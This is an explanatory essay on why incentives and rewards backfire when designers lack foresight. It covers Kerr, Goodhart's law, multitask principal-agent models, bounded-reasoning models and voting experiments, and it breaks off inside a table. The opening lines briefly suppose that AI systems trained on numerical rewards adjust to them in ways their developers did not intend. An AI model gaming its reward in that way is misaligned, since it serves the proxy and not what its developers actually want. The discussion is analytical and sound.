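# Unintended effects of rewards and incentives when designers have limited foresight

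## What it means to neglect the effects of a rule

An incentive is a reward or penalty that someone attaches to behaviour to change it. Bonuses, fines, taxes and performance targets are incentives, and so are the numerical rewards that developers use to train AI systems. All of them can have unintended effects, because people and systems may adjust to a rule in ways its maker did not want. Sociologists, economists and management scholars have described such effects since at least the 1930s. Whether rule-makers could have foreseen these effects but failed to think about them is a separate and harder question, because a bad outcome can have several causes.

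Suppose ten people staff a company's help desk. Each answers 40 calls a day and solves the caller's problem in 36. Customers complain about the wait, so the manager offers a bonus of one euro for every call answered. A month later, each worker answers 60 calls a day and solves the problem in 30. Staff have found that they can raise the count fastest by cutting difficult calls short, and customers who still have a problem ring again, which raises it further. The desk now takes 600 calls a day instead of 400, solves 300 problems instead of 360, and costs 600 euros more a day.

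The manager is the *designer*, the person or body that sets the rule, incentive or reward. A voter, a regulator or an AI developer can also be a designer. The workers are the *agents*, the people, organisations or AI systems whose behaviour the designer means to change. The manager wants solved problems and short queues, but she pays workers by the number of calls. That number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what they actually want. Designers often pick a proxy because the data are already available. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score for scientists based on how often other papers cite theirs. Its inventor recommended it as easy for anyone to compute from an existing database.

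The *direct effect* of a rule is what it would change if everyone went on behaving as before. At the help desk, the only direct effect is an extra 400 euros a day in wages. Every other change is an *indirect effect*, which happens because people or systems adjust their behaviour to the rule. Economists also call these second-order or equilibrium effects. The manager must have expected her staff to respond to the bonus, since it would otherwise be pointless. She counted on less idle time between calls but did not account for the shorter calls or the customers who rang back. The designer of a tax can leave out indirect effects entirely. For example, a finance minister who estimates revenue by multiplying a new tax rate by last year's sales has assumed that nobody will buy less.

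The economist Robert Lucas accused the Keynesian policymakers of his day of something close to this. *Recursive expectations approach in policymaking* summarizes his criticism as being that they assumed people would react to a policy mechanically, following a fixed consumption or investment function. According to the paper, policymakers now consider more carefully how people think, but mainly people within their own jurisdiction, and they may assume that everyone outside it will behave as before. A manager makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale when she thinks carefully about how her staff will respond to a rule but forgets her customers.

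### Bounded rationality and limited foresight

Economic theory long assumed a decision-maker who could not neglect the effects of a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this "economic man" as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the skill to work out which is best. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing him with someone whose knowledge and computing power are closer to those of real people.

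In the classical model of choice, as Simon formalized it, a person chooses from a set of possible actions. Each action *a* can lead to any outcome in a set Sₐ, and each outcome *s* has a value V(s) and a probability Pₐ(s). One classical rule is to multiply value by probability for every outcome in Sₐ, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. This requires the chooser to have already listed everything that might happen, so the model leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

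In 1955, Simon suggested that people often simplify their decisions. They sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look for an action that seems to lead only to satisfactory ones, and stop when they find it. In the middle of a chess game, sixteen moves, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in the two positions Simon examined, his procedure left fewer than 100 lines of play worth looking at. He introduced the term *bounded rationality* for this general approach in 1957.

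In Simon's notation, the help-desk manager's set Sₐ for her bonus is too small, but that is not necessarily a fault. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person betting on a remote digit of pi. Classical theory would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A designer may likewise be right to leave some responses unexplored. Bounded rationality explains why designers overlook things, but not whether they overlook more than they should.

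*Limited foresight* is one kind of bound, in which a person predicts only some of the later steps or responses that a choice sets off. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) defines a player's foresight as the number of future stages that she can observe or understand from each of her moves. In the bonus example, the manager moves first, the workers then decide how to handle calls, and the customers then decide whether to ring back. A manager who sees one stage ahead will expect shorter calls, but only one who sees two stages ahead will expect repeat calls to increase the count she pays for. Players in Rampal's model are also uncertain how far their opponents can see. Similarly, a designer may look far enough ahead herself but underestimate how quickly the agents will work out what earns the reward.

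### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Sociologists had taken up the subject two decades before Simon. In 1936 Robert K. Merton published an essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, which, according to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, sociologists credit almost unanimously with having started their debate. Merton asked what stops people from anticipating the results of their own actions, and his answers usually appear as a list of five:

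- ignorance, when people lack the knowledge they would need;
- error, for instance the assumption that what worked before will work again;
- the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the immediate result so much that later ones drop out of consideration;
- basic values, when someone acts because a principle demands it and does not ask what will follow;
- predictions that change the behaviour they are about once they become public.

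Later writers divide the list differently. Mica, for example, lists complexity separately from ignorance. The items also differ in how much blame they carry, since a person who lacks knowledge that nobody has is less at fault than one who wants a result too much to consider its other effects.

The classic on the subject in management research is Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which he published in 1975 and updated in 1995. Kerr's claim is that many reward systems pay for behaviour that the rewarder is trying to discourage, while the behaviour that the rewarder wants earns nothing. Universities are one of his examples. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but it rewards them almost entirely for research and publications, and so it is rational for them to put their time there. (Economists have since given this kind of problem a mathematical form,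 the multitask model.)

Kerr's richest example is the claims division of an American insurance company, which measured how accurately staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This count reflected underpayments but missed most overpayments, because customers who received too much mostly kept quiet. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations had taken place, but writing to ask would have hurt another measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", and the annual pay rise gave them little reason to resist it. Outstanding workers got 5 percent, nearly everyone else got 4, and those guilty of gross negligence got 3, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the entire rise. Kerr remarks that the company hoped for performance but got attendance,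 which was what it rewarded.

Two general laws date from the same decade as Kerr's first version. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

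Goodhart's law applies even to real regularities because, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, these can depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Before the bonus, the help-desk workers who answered the most calls may well have been the ones who solved the most problems. The link held because nobody had a reason to break it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits a shorter, well-known form of the law to Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It explains that a measure changes the behaviour of both the people who use it and the people whose work it measures. Researchers chase publications once their livelihood depends on them, and university managers count publications instead of judging the content of research.

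*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces this idea through Merton, Kerr and Goodhart (whose claim to have been first is disputed) and describes the unintended consequence in cases like Kerr's as quite predictable. Neither law shows whether the designers in those cases predicted it, because a measure can collapse even when its designer fully expected it to.

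### Four reasons why a rule may turn out badly

When a rule backfires, the facts usually allow several explanations, some kinder to the designer than foolishness and some harsher. Stories about such rules, like the often-told one about a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them, tend to make the designer look foolish.

Sometimes nobody could have known how agents would respond, because the rule had no precedent or the agents found a method nobody had thought of. Unforeseen effects can also be good. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies*, an interview study with policymakers and evaluators, mentions a smoking ban that reduced deaths from heart disease in the short term, when its planners had expected only long-term benefits.

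In other cases the designer foresaw the harm and accepted it. People in the same interviews regarded some harmful side effects as acceptable. For example, schemes that encourage children to cycle to school improve their health but can also lead to more injuries. Kerr allows for such trade-offs when he lists "morality or equity rather than efficiency" among his four causes of bad reward systems. He argues that American soldiers in Vietnam had little reason to obey dangerous orders because they went home after a fixed tour of duty, whatever the state of the war. An army might know that and still prefer fixed tours because they spread the risks of service more evenly.

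A designer may also want something other than the stated goal. Kerr calls this hypocrisy. He writes that in many American jurisdictions, judges' election campaigns promise toughness on crime even though defence attorneys largely fund them and the law bars prosecutors from contributing. Boettger and Greer (1994) offer a more charitable reading in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, a direct reply to Kerr. They argue that modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a sophisticated organisation may then deliberately reward A while still hoping for B. One of their examples is a police department, whose working goals may require a good deal of "social work". Other designers have never settled what they want, and *Building less-flawed metrics* counts this confusion among the main causes of failed metrics.

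A designer *neglects* a foreseeable indirect effect by not giving it due weight when choosing a rule. The other two causes on Kerr's list are closest to this. He thinks managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria and apply simple numerical standards outside the highly predictable kinds of work where these succeed. They also overemphasise behaviour that is easy to see, so publications count for more than teaching, and home runs for more than helping a teammate around the bases.

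### Three conditions for neglect

To distinguish neglect from the alternatives, we need to show that the response to a rule was foreseeable, that the designer predicted a different response, and that they chose the rule because of this prediction. We should judge the evidence from votes, forecasts, fines and the training of AI models by these conditions. Evidence that a rule caused harm, however severe, is not enough to show neglect.

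| Explanation | Condition that fails | Evidence that would point to it at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known | The response was foreseeable | No earlier bonus of this kind had shortened calls, and experienced staff did not expect it to |
| Accepted cost | The designer predicted something else | A note from before the launch estimates the repeat calls and judges shorter queues to be worth them |
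| Another goal | The prediction drove the choice | The manager's own pay depends on the number of calls answered |
| Neglect | None | Team leaders warned of shorter calls, the manager's plan assumed no loss of solved problems, and she would have dropped the bonus had she believed the warning |

Whether an effect is foreseeable depends on who is trying to foresee it. *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 mitigation measures matter*, a guide for researchers, advises them to specify for whom a consequence was anticipated, because the answer varies with people's position and even their imagination. A fair standard is what the designer could have worked out from information available at the time, with effort proportionate to the stakes. Warnings given before the decision are good evidence that an effect was foreseeable, as are earlier rules of the same kind that had the same result. Being able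 to explain the outcome afterwards is poor evidence, since most outcomes look obvious once they have happened.

A designer who never considers a response has in practice assumed that it will not occur, and one who expects a tenth of its real size is also mistaken. It is hard to find out what designers expected. In *The unintended consequences of combining equity measures with performance-based financing*, a study of a health programme in Burkina Faso, the evaluators counted an effect as anticipated if the programme's implementation guides addressed it. However, the guides were sometimes vague, and the people who wrote such guides did not always know the research or openly disclose undesirable effects. If a guide omits an effect, its writers may have missed it or may have preferred not to mention it. Confident public statements are also weak evidence, because policymakers often felt that they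 were fighting to maintain a position and found it difficult to admit to uncertainty, according to *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies*. A private forecast from before the launch is better evidence than a guide or a public statement.

The link between prediction and choice is the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns what the designer would have done with a better forecast. An experimenter can give some participants the correct forecast and see whether they choose differently from the rest, but it matters whether the choice has real consequences. *Side effects may include* found that people evaluating policies tended to leave out side effects, but the policies were hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge that people might think harder about a policy that affected them. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is only indirect. A designer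 who withdraws a rule as soon as its side effects appear probably did not want them, though she may just be giving in to complaints.

Kerr's cases meet these conditions to varying degrees. In Broward County, Florida, a court-appointed psychiatrist earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr clearly thinks that the fees explain the verdicts. Without the figure for a county that pays a flat fee, we can't rule out that families bring only clear cases to court, in which case the fees may have had little effect for anyone to foresee. He is more persuasive on foreseeability in general. He points out that parents who let one child cut the cake and the other choose the first piece already understand the principle, and that the same principle applies in organisations.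 He also says that the chances are "excellent" that managers who examine their reward systems will be surprised by what they find. This amounts to a claim that their predictions were wrong, but he reports no survey of what managers expected. The managers of the insurance company may never have noticed the overpayments, or they may have decided that overpaying cost less than slow claims and angry customers.

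## What theory predicts with and without foresight

A designer can distort the behaviour she pays for even if she foresees every response to her rule. Economists showed this in the early 1990s with models in which she knows the agent's preferences exactly and picks the best rule available, but still gets too much of whatever she can measure. These models are a benchmark for studying limited foresight because the harm in them comes from a poor measure, not from the designer's failure to think ahead. Other models describe people who reason incompletely, but these models differ on what such a person would overlook.

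### Paying for one task out of two

The standard economic model of incentive pay has a principal (the designer) and an agent with a single task. A bonus makes the agent work harder, but it also makes his pay depend partly on luck. A cautious agent wants compensation for that risk, and the principal weighs this cost against the extra effort. If nothing else mattered, performance pay would be common wherever good measures exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, called it a puzzle that employment contracts so often specify fixed wages. Their explanation was that most jobs involve several tasks, or one task with several dimensions, so a bonus also affects how the agent divides his attention.

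They illustrated this with the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further than drilling and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

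In the model, the teacher chooses an amount of effort t₁ for tested skills and t₂ for untested ones, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂) but observes only a test result, which equals t₁ plus random error. She pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point. If the best contract still leaves the teacher doing some of each task, then the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

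Here B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on tested skills, and B₂ is the same for untested skills. The terms with two subscripts describe how the cost of one more unit of effort rises as the teacher does more. The most important term is the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, the amount of untested teaching that the teacher drops for each unit he adds to tested teaching. In the denominator, r is his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error in the test. A higher value of either lowers the bonus, as in the model with one task. The new idea is in the numerator, where the principal should subtract the value of the untested teaching she loses.

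Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 1.5 an hour. The best bonus for a teacher who does not mind risk is then 0.25 instead of 1. If the other teaching is worth more than 2 an hour, the formula gives a negative bonus, which penalizes good scores. Teachers could easily avoid the penalty by letting scores fall, so the principal does best to pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching basic skills instead makes the other teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher than in the one-task model.

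A principal who pays 0.25 knows that she loses half an hour of other teaching for every hour she gains. She has judged that loss worth accepting, though parents who notice it may think she overlooked it.

### A bonus that destroys the value of the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom also analysed a case in which the agent finds two tasks equally tiring, so the burden on him depends only on his total effort, and he is happy to work up to some limit without extra pay. Only one task can be measured, but the work is worthless without the other. They proved that the best contract of the form they considered then pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

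An example with invented numbers has the same structure. The agent puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into the other. His cost is (a₁ + a₂ − 10)²/2, and the work is worth 2·a₁·a₂ to the designer. Without a bonus he supplies a total of 10 units, because his cost is zero there and higher at any other total. He doesn't care how he divides the 10 units, so he splits them evenly when the designer asks him to. The work is then worth 2 × 5 × 5 = 50.

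The designer can measure only a₁, and she considers a bonus of 2 for each unit of it. She has heard that workers elsewhere raised their total effort to 12 under such a bonus. She assumes her agent will do the same and keep splitting his effort evenly, so she expects 6 units on each task. The agent sees that a unit of effort earns him 2 on the first task and nothing on the second. He moves all his effort to the first task and increases it to 12 units, where the bonus for another unit would no longer outweigh the added effort.

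| | a₁ | a₂ | Value of the work | Bonus paid | Left for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bonus, as the designer expects | 6 | 6 | 72 | 12 | 60 |
| Bonus, as the agent responds | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 | −24 |

The designer correctly predicted how hard the agent would work, and her only mistake was about which task he would work on. A smaller bonus would not have helped, since even a tenth of a unit of pay would draw all his effort to the first task. A designer with foresight would therefore keep the fixed wage. This all-or-nothing result assumes that the agent finds the two tasks perfectly interchangeable. If he disliked putting all his effort into one task, he would keep doing some of the second, and a weak bonus could be worthwhile, as it was for the teacher.

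Instead of changing pay, the designer can make the unmeasured task more attractive by restricting whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should limit private business at work most strictly in jobs whose results are hard to measure. Unlike a salesperson on commission, an official on a fixed wage has no pay incentive to get back to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended giving one employee the most easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest.

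### Weak incentives as a sign of foresight

If designers understand this, bonuses should be weak or absent in jobs with important tasks that nobody can measure. Prendergast (1999) made a similar prediction in a survey of research on incentives in firms: employers should avoid explicit performance pay where employees have many opportunities to shift effort between activities.

Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to several patterns that fit their theory. American fast-food chains ran some restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The franchisee also owned the future value of the business and so had a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on commission could raise this year's sales in ways that reduced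 that value. Among makers of electronic components, the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff rather than independent agents was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales.

These patterns do not prove that employers foresaw the distortions. A firm that tried a bonus, regretted it and returned to fixed wages would look the same as one that chose fixed wages because it predicted the problem. There are also other explanations for the patterns. Home renovation contracts, for example, rarely reward the builder for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed this to the difficulty of specifying and monitoring the quality of the work, but they conceded that frequent design changes would make a deadline clause useless anyway.

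Their benchmark also assumes that the designer knows every task the agent might turn to and how he would trade one off against another. Later work on robust contracts relaxes this assumption.

### A measure that rewards effort at the wrong moments

Distortion can also arise within a single task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) examined contracts that pay for something other than the principal's real objective. He found that they generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk, and that the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's model, the agent puts effort into the wrong situations because the measure does not accurately reflect where effort is most valuable.

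Suppose a salesman meets new and regular customers equally often. With a new customer, each unit of effort adds 3 to the month's sales but only 1 to the firm's profit, because most new customers never return. With a regular, it adds 1 to sales and 3 to profit. Effort e costs him e²/2, so he adds effort until any more would cost him more than it earns him. Ideally he would put in 1 unit with a new customer and 3 with a regular. With a commission rate of b on sales, he instead puts in 3b with a new customer and b with a regular.

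If the firm could pay him on profit, the average customer would bring in 2.5 after subtracting the cost of his effort from profit. If the firm pays him on sales, the best commission is 0.6, which brings in 0.9. (The best commission is the average product of effort's effects on profit and sales, divided by the average square of its effect on sales, or 3/5.) A less careful manager notices that effort adds an average of 2 to both sales and profit, treats the two as the same thing, and pays a commission of 1, which brings in only 0.5.

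Her result is 2.0 short of the ideal. Only 0.4 of that is due to her mistake, since the manager with perfect foresight also loses the other 1.6. The salesman works three times as hard on new customers as on regulars under either manager, so an observer cannot tell from his priorities alone which of them he works for.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Models of incomplete reasoning start from games in which people have to predict each other. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects random numbers, with an average of 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Most of Nagel's players stopped reasoning much earlier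 and chose numbers well above 0.

*Level-k* models classify people by how many steps of reasoning they take. Someone at level 0 does not reason about others, and someone at any higher level gives the best response to the belief that everyone else is exactly one level below. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that each person believes the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted many games. With that average, a level-2 player believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, so in Nagel's game she would pick 27 instead of 22.

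To apply these models to rules, we have to decide what level 0 means. The natural choice is an agent who goes on behaving as before, though the theory doesn't require it. A level-1 designer then judges a rule by its direct effect alone. She supports rules that would help if behaviour stayed the same, and opposes those whose benefits come entirely from a change in behaviour. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) suggests that voters may make mistakes of both kinds. They may expect too much of wider roads because they forget that better roads encourage driving. They may also reject a carbon tax because it raises prices directly but lowers emissions only indirectly.

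A level-2 planner can make the opposite mistake. She expects each driver to assume that all the others will stay where they were, so the wider road looks empty to everyone, and she predicts that far too many drivers will rush to use it. A level-3 planner expects drivers to fear this rush and keep away. Level-k planners therefore don't always underestimate indirect effects. In a cognitive hierarchy, predictions vary less from level to level because the planner always believes that some drivers won't react at all.

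Neither model explains the failed bonus in the worked example well. A level-1 designer would expect the agent to go on doing 5 and 5, and so see a cost of 10 and no benefit. A level-2 designer would correctly predict 12 and 0, because a single agent has nobody else to predict. Neither would introduce the bonus, whereas the designer in the example did, having foreseen only part of the agent's response.

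### Seeing clearly up to a horizon

*Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) models people who predict the near future perfectly and do not consider what comes after it. Two players take turns indefinitely. For each available action, player *i* forecasts the next *nᵢ* moves and calculates her average payoff over that stretch. She then chooses the action with the highest average. The players are in equilibrium when all these forecasts are correct, including those for actions they do not choose. A player with *n* = 0 is entirely short-sighted, and one with infinite *n* is the perfectly rational player of standard theory.

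A bonus might bring in 10 in each of its first two quarters, then lose 50 in the third as dissatisfied customers leave. A designer who looks two quarters ahead sees an average gain of 10 per quarter and introduces the bonus. One who looks three quarters ahead sees an average loss of 10 per quarter and does not. The short-sighted designer predicts the first two quarters correctly, whereas a level-1 designer is wrong from the first day about how agents will respond.

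Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, showed how players could learn to make correct forecasts during the game. Each player starts with a finite list of forecasting rules and usually acts on the one that seems most plausible. When a rule's prediction fails, it becomes a little less plausible. Occasionally a player takes an unplanned action by mistake. Jehiel proved that as such mistakes become very rare, the players almost certainly end up in a limited forecast equilibrium.

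This result depends on the mistakes, because without them players can settle into a pattern in which their forecasts are right for the actions they take and wrong for the ones they never try. For example, a manager who has always paid a bonus could stay wrong about what would happen without it until a payroll error suspended it for a month. The learning process also needs repetition, so there is no reason to expect it to produce correct forecasts about a new kind of rule.

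Limited foresight does not always make people worse off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better in any single round by defecting. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) found that short horizons can lead such players to cooperate. We therefore cannot infer from a designer's short horizon that her rule will fail.

### Treating different situations as alike

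In 2005 Jehiel proposed another model, the *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*. Its players sort situations into groups and know only how others behave on average in each group. They expect that average behaviour in every situation in the group and choose their best action given this expectation. In equilibrium, the averages are correct.

A hypothetical town charges 3 euros for parking on half of all days, chosen at random. On free days 100 cars use the car park, and on charging days 40 do. An official who pools all the days sees an average of 70 cars, so she expects 210 euros on a charging day, but the town collects 120. Her average is accurate and stays accurate as she adds more days, so experience alone may not correct her. She would have to keep separate records for free and charging days, or compare the revenue with her forecast and ask why they differ.

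This model can explain the failed bonus if we treat the agent's choice as two decisions: how much effort to supply and how to divide it. Suppose the designer tracks total effort separately for workers with and without a bonus, perhaps because hours appear on the payroll. But she has only one overall figure for how workers divide their effort, and it comes almost entirely from workers without a bonus. She will then correctly expect a total effort of 12 but wrongly expect a nearly even split.

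Dal Bó and colleagues separate a policy's direct effect from the effects of people adjusting their own behaviour and of others adjusting theirs. They point out that underestimating these adjustments resembles Jehiel's model, but they do not treat the two as identical. Participants in their experiment partly understood that other people's actions depend on the rules, whereas someone in Jehiel's model who lumps two sets of rules together expects others to behave exactly the same under both.

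### When thinking costs too much

The models so far treat limits on reasoning as fixed. Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) makes the amount of thinking a choice. A buyer and a seller can sign a contract for a familiar design that both know may turn out to be unsuitable. Before signing, they can spend time and money on working out what might go wrong. If they discover the problem, they write a better design into the contract. Otherwise, they have to renegotiate later, and the seller may be able to charge the buyer heavily for the change.

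In this model a sensible party can leave some contingencies unexamined, and the same reasoning applies to the bonus in the worked example. Suppose the designer thinks the agent has a 10 percent chance of abandoning the second task and a 90 percent chance of splitting his effort evenly. If she introduces the bonus without finding out which he will do, she can expect 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 24 = 51.6, slightly more than the 50 she has now. If she finds out first, she can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59, because she will drop the bonus when it would fail. Finding out is therefore worth 7.4 to her. If it costs 10, she should introduce the bonus without finding out.

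If the 10 percent is a fair estimate, one in ten such designers will lose 24 and look foolish, even though each made the best decision with the means available. This gives a more exact meaning to the idea that designers owe effort in proportion to the stakes. It also means that blame depends on whether the estimate was reasonable. A designer who had seen the same bonus fail at three other firms could not reasonably use 10 percent.

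In Tirole's model, the buyer may also put more effort into anticipating problems than is worthwhile for her and the seller together. Part of her benefit is a stronger bargaining position, which shifts gains from the seller to her without increasing the total. This is the only model described here in which people may put too much effort into foresight.

### Policymakers who assume obedience

*Unintended Consequences* (Chollete and Harrison, 2021) models a policymaker who introduces a rule restricting some harmful activity. A share of citizens break the rule or find a way around it. The policymaker does not know this share and acts as if it were zero. The paper calls this *ambiguity neglect*, where ambiguity means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In one of its examples, Mexico City banned each car from the road on one weekday, and many drivers got around the ban by buying a second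 car. The share may be hard to estimate because even the citizens may not know in advance how they will respond to a new kind of rule.

In the model, a citizen gets a personal benefit *u* from obeying and a larger one, *uᶜ*, from evading the rule. The activity's effect on everyone else then multiplies these benefits by X if all citizens obey, or by a smaller number, Xⁿᵉᵗ, if some do not. The policymaker plans for an average welfare of *u*·X. The actual average is

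[*p*·*uᶜ* + (1 − *p*)·*u*]·Xⁿᵉᵗ

Chollete and Harrison give a numerical example in which *u* is 2, *uᶜ* is 10, X is 2 and Xⁿᵉᵗ is one half. The policymaker plans for 4 and gets 1 + 4*p*. They call the policy ineffective once *p* exceeds three-quarters.

At the three-quarters threshold, actual welfare reaches the planned 4, so the paper counterintuitively describes the policy as ineffective when evasion leaves citizens better off on average than full obedience would have. In the example, welfare rises with each additional person who evades the rule, because Xⁿᵉᵗ stays the same however many do so. That hardly fits Mexico City, where every extra car added to the pollution. A comparison with welfare before the policy would be more informative, but the paper only mentions one and concentrates on the comparison with the plan.

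The assumption that the policymaker sets *p* to zero is more useful than the welfare calculation. It formalises Lucas's complaint that policymakers treated behaviour as fixed, and Chollete and Harrison offer several reasons for it. Some are cognitive, such as limited attention or difficulty processing small probabilities. Others are political, such as that a policymaker who admits uncertainty may look weak, or that she has to be seen to act. In the political cases, she may privately have a good estimate of *p* but be acting for the sake of her career, so a better forecast would not change her choice.

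### Where the models disagree

All the models of incomplete reasoning allow a designer to choose a bad rule, but they predict different mistakes and different remedies.

| Model | What the designer gets wrong | What should help her |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k | The number of steps in other people's reasoning; she may over- or underestimate the response | Explaining the next step to her |
| Cognitive hierarchy | The share of people who do not respond | Figures on how many people responded to similar rules |
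| Limited horizon | Nothing up to the horizon, anything after it | Bringing late effects forward, or a longer evaluation period |
| Analogy-based expectations | The difference between behaviour under two rules | Separate records for each rule |
| Costly thinking | Contingencies that seemed too unlikely or too expensive to examine | Cheaper analysis, or higher stakes |
| Ambiguity neglect | The chance that people evade the rule | Asking citizens beforehand how they would respond, unless politics is the reason for the neglect |

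An experimenter could use these differences to test which model fits. Delaying a harmful effect without making it harder to work out should mislead a designer with a limited horizon, but should not make a level-k designer do worse. Adding another group whose response depends on the first group's should make a level-k designer do worse, even if everything happens within a day. Higher stakes should improve decisions if people have been avoiding the effort of reasoning further, but should help little if they are unable to do so.

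Records of real rules rarely include such variations, and a single failure usually fits several of the models. A manager who sets a bonus that drives customers away after a year may have looked only two quarters ahead, or may have decided that a study of customer loyalty cost too much. The models show how neglect could arise in a person who reasons in a particular way, but only observation can establish how many people reason that way. Even the average of 1.5 steps comes from laboratory games, in which players were trying to outguess one another rather than design rules.

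## Experiments in which people vote on rules

In a voting experiment, participants vote on a rule and then earn money under it, so each is both designer and agent. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they know which rule is better. They can also ask voters how they expect others to behave, and give some voters different information to see whether their votes change. Dal Bó and colleagues used such an experiment to test their hypothesis that voters underestimate how much other people will change their behavior in response to a policy.

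### A tax that leaves everyone better off

Their participants played a simple game in pairs, in which each player either cooperates or defects. One version was a Prisoners' Dilemma with the following payoffs in points, Player A's first:

| Prisoners' Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 9, 9 | 3, 11 |
| A defects | 11, 3 | 5, 5 |

A and B each earn 2 points more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both should therefore defect and earn 5 each, although they would earn 9 each if both cooperated.

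The other version adds a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The researchers call it the Harmony Game:

| Harmony Game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| A defects | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff, and nobody gets the revenue back. But each player now earns 1 point more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both should cooperate and earn 8 points a round, 3 more than without the tax.

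Suppose both players are defecting and earning 5 each. If the tax is introduced and neither player changes their behavior, each earns 1, so the direct effect is −4. If A then switches to cooperation while B still defects, A earns 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1 from her own switch. If B also switches, A earns 8, a gain of 6 from B's switch. These effects add up to the 3 points: −4 + 1 + 6 = 3.

A voter who considers only the tax expects to lose 4 points, and one who also realises that she will change her own behaviour still expects to lose 3. The tax looks attractive only to a voter who also expects others to change their behaviour. A voter who would choose the action that earns her more points in each game expects to gain 6*d* − 3 points from the tax, where *d* is the increase she expects in the share of others who cooperate. She should vote for the tax if she expects that share to rise by more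 than 50 percentage points.

Voters who already live under the tax face the opposite temptation, to abolish it, because each would earn 9 instead of 8 if everyone went on cooperating. But without the tax, a player who defects alone earns 11, and once the others defect too, she earns only 5.

### A narrow majority for the worse game

Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 768 students at the University of California, Berkeley, and Brown University. Participants first played one of the two games for five rounds, each time against a different member of their group of six. They then joined new groups of six for another five rounds. The researchers varied which game people played first and how each group got its second game.

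| Version | First game | Who chose the second game | First vote for the Prisoners' Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Prisoners' Dilemma | Computer, at random | No vote |
| Reverse Control | Harmony Game | Computer, at random | No vote |
| Random Dictator | Prisoners' Dilemma | One randomly drawn voter | 53.0% |
| Reverse Random Dictator | Harmony Game | One randomly drawn voter | 50.0% |
| Majority Once | Prisoners' Dilemma | Majority | 60.8% |
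| Majority Repeated | Prisoners' Dilemma | Majority, before every round | 50.8% |

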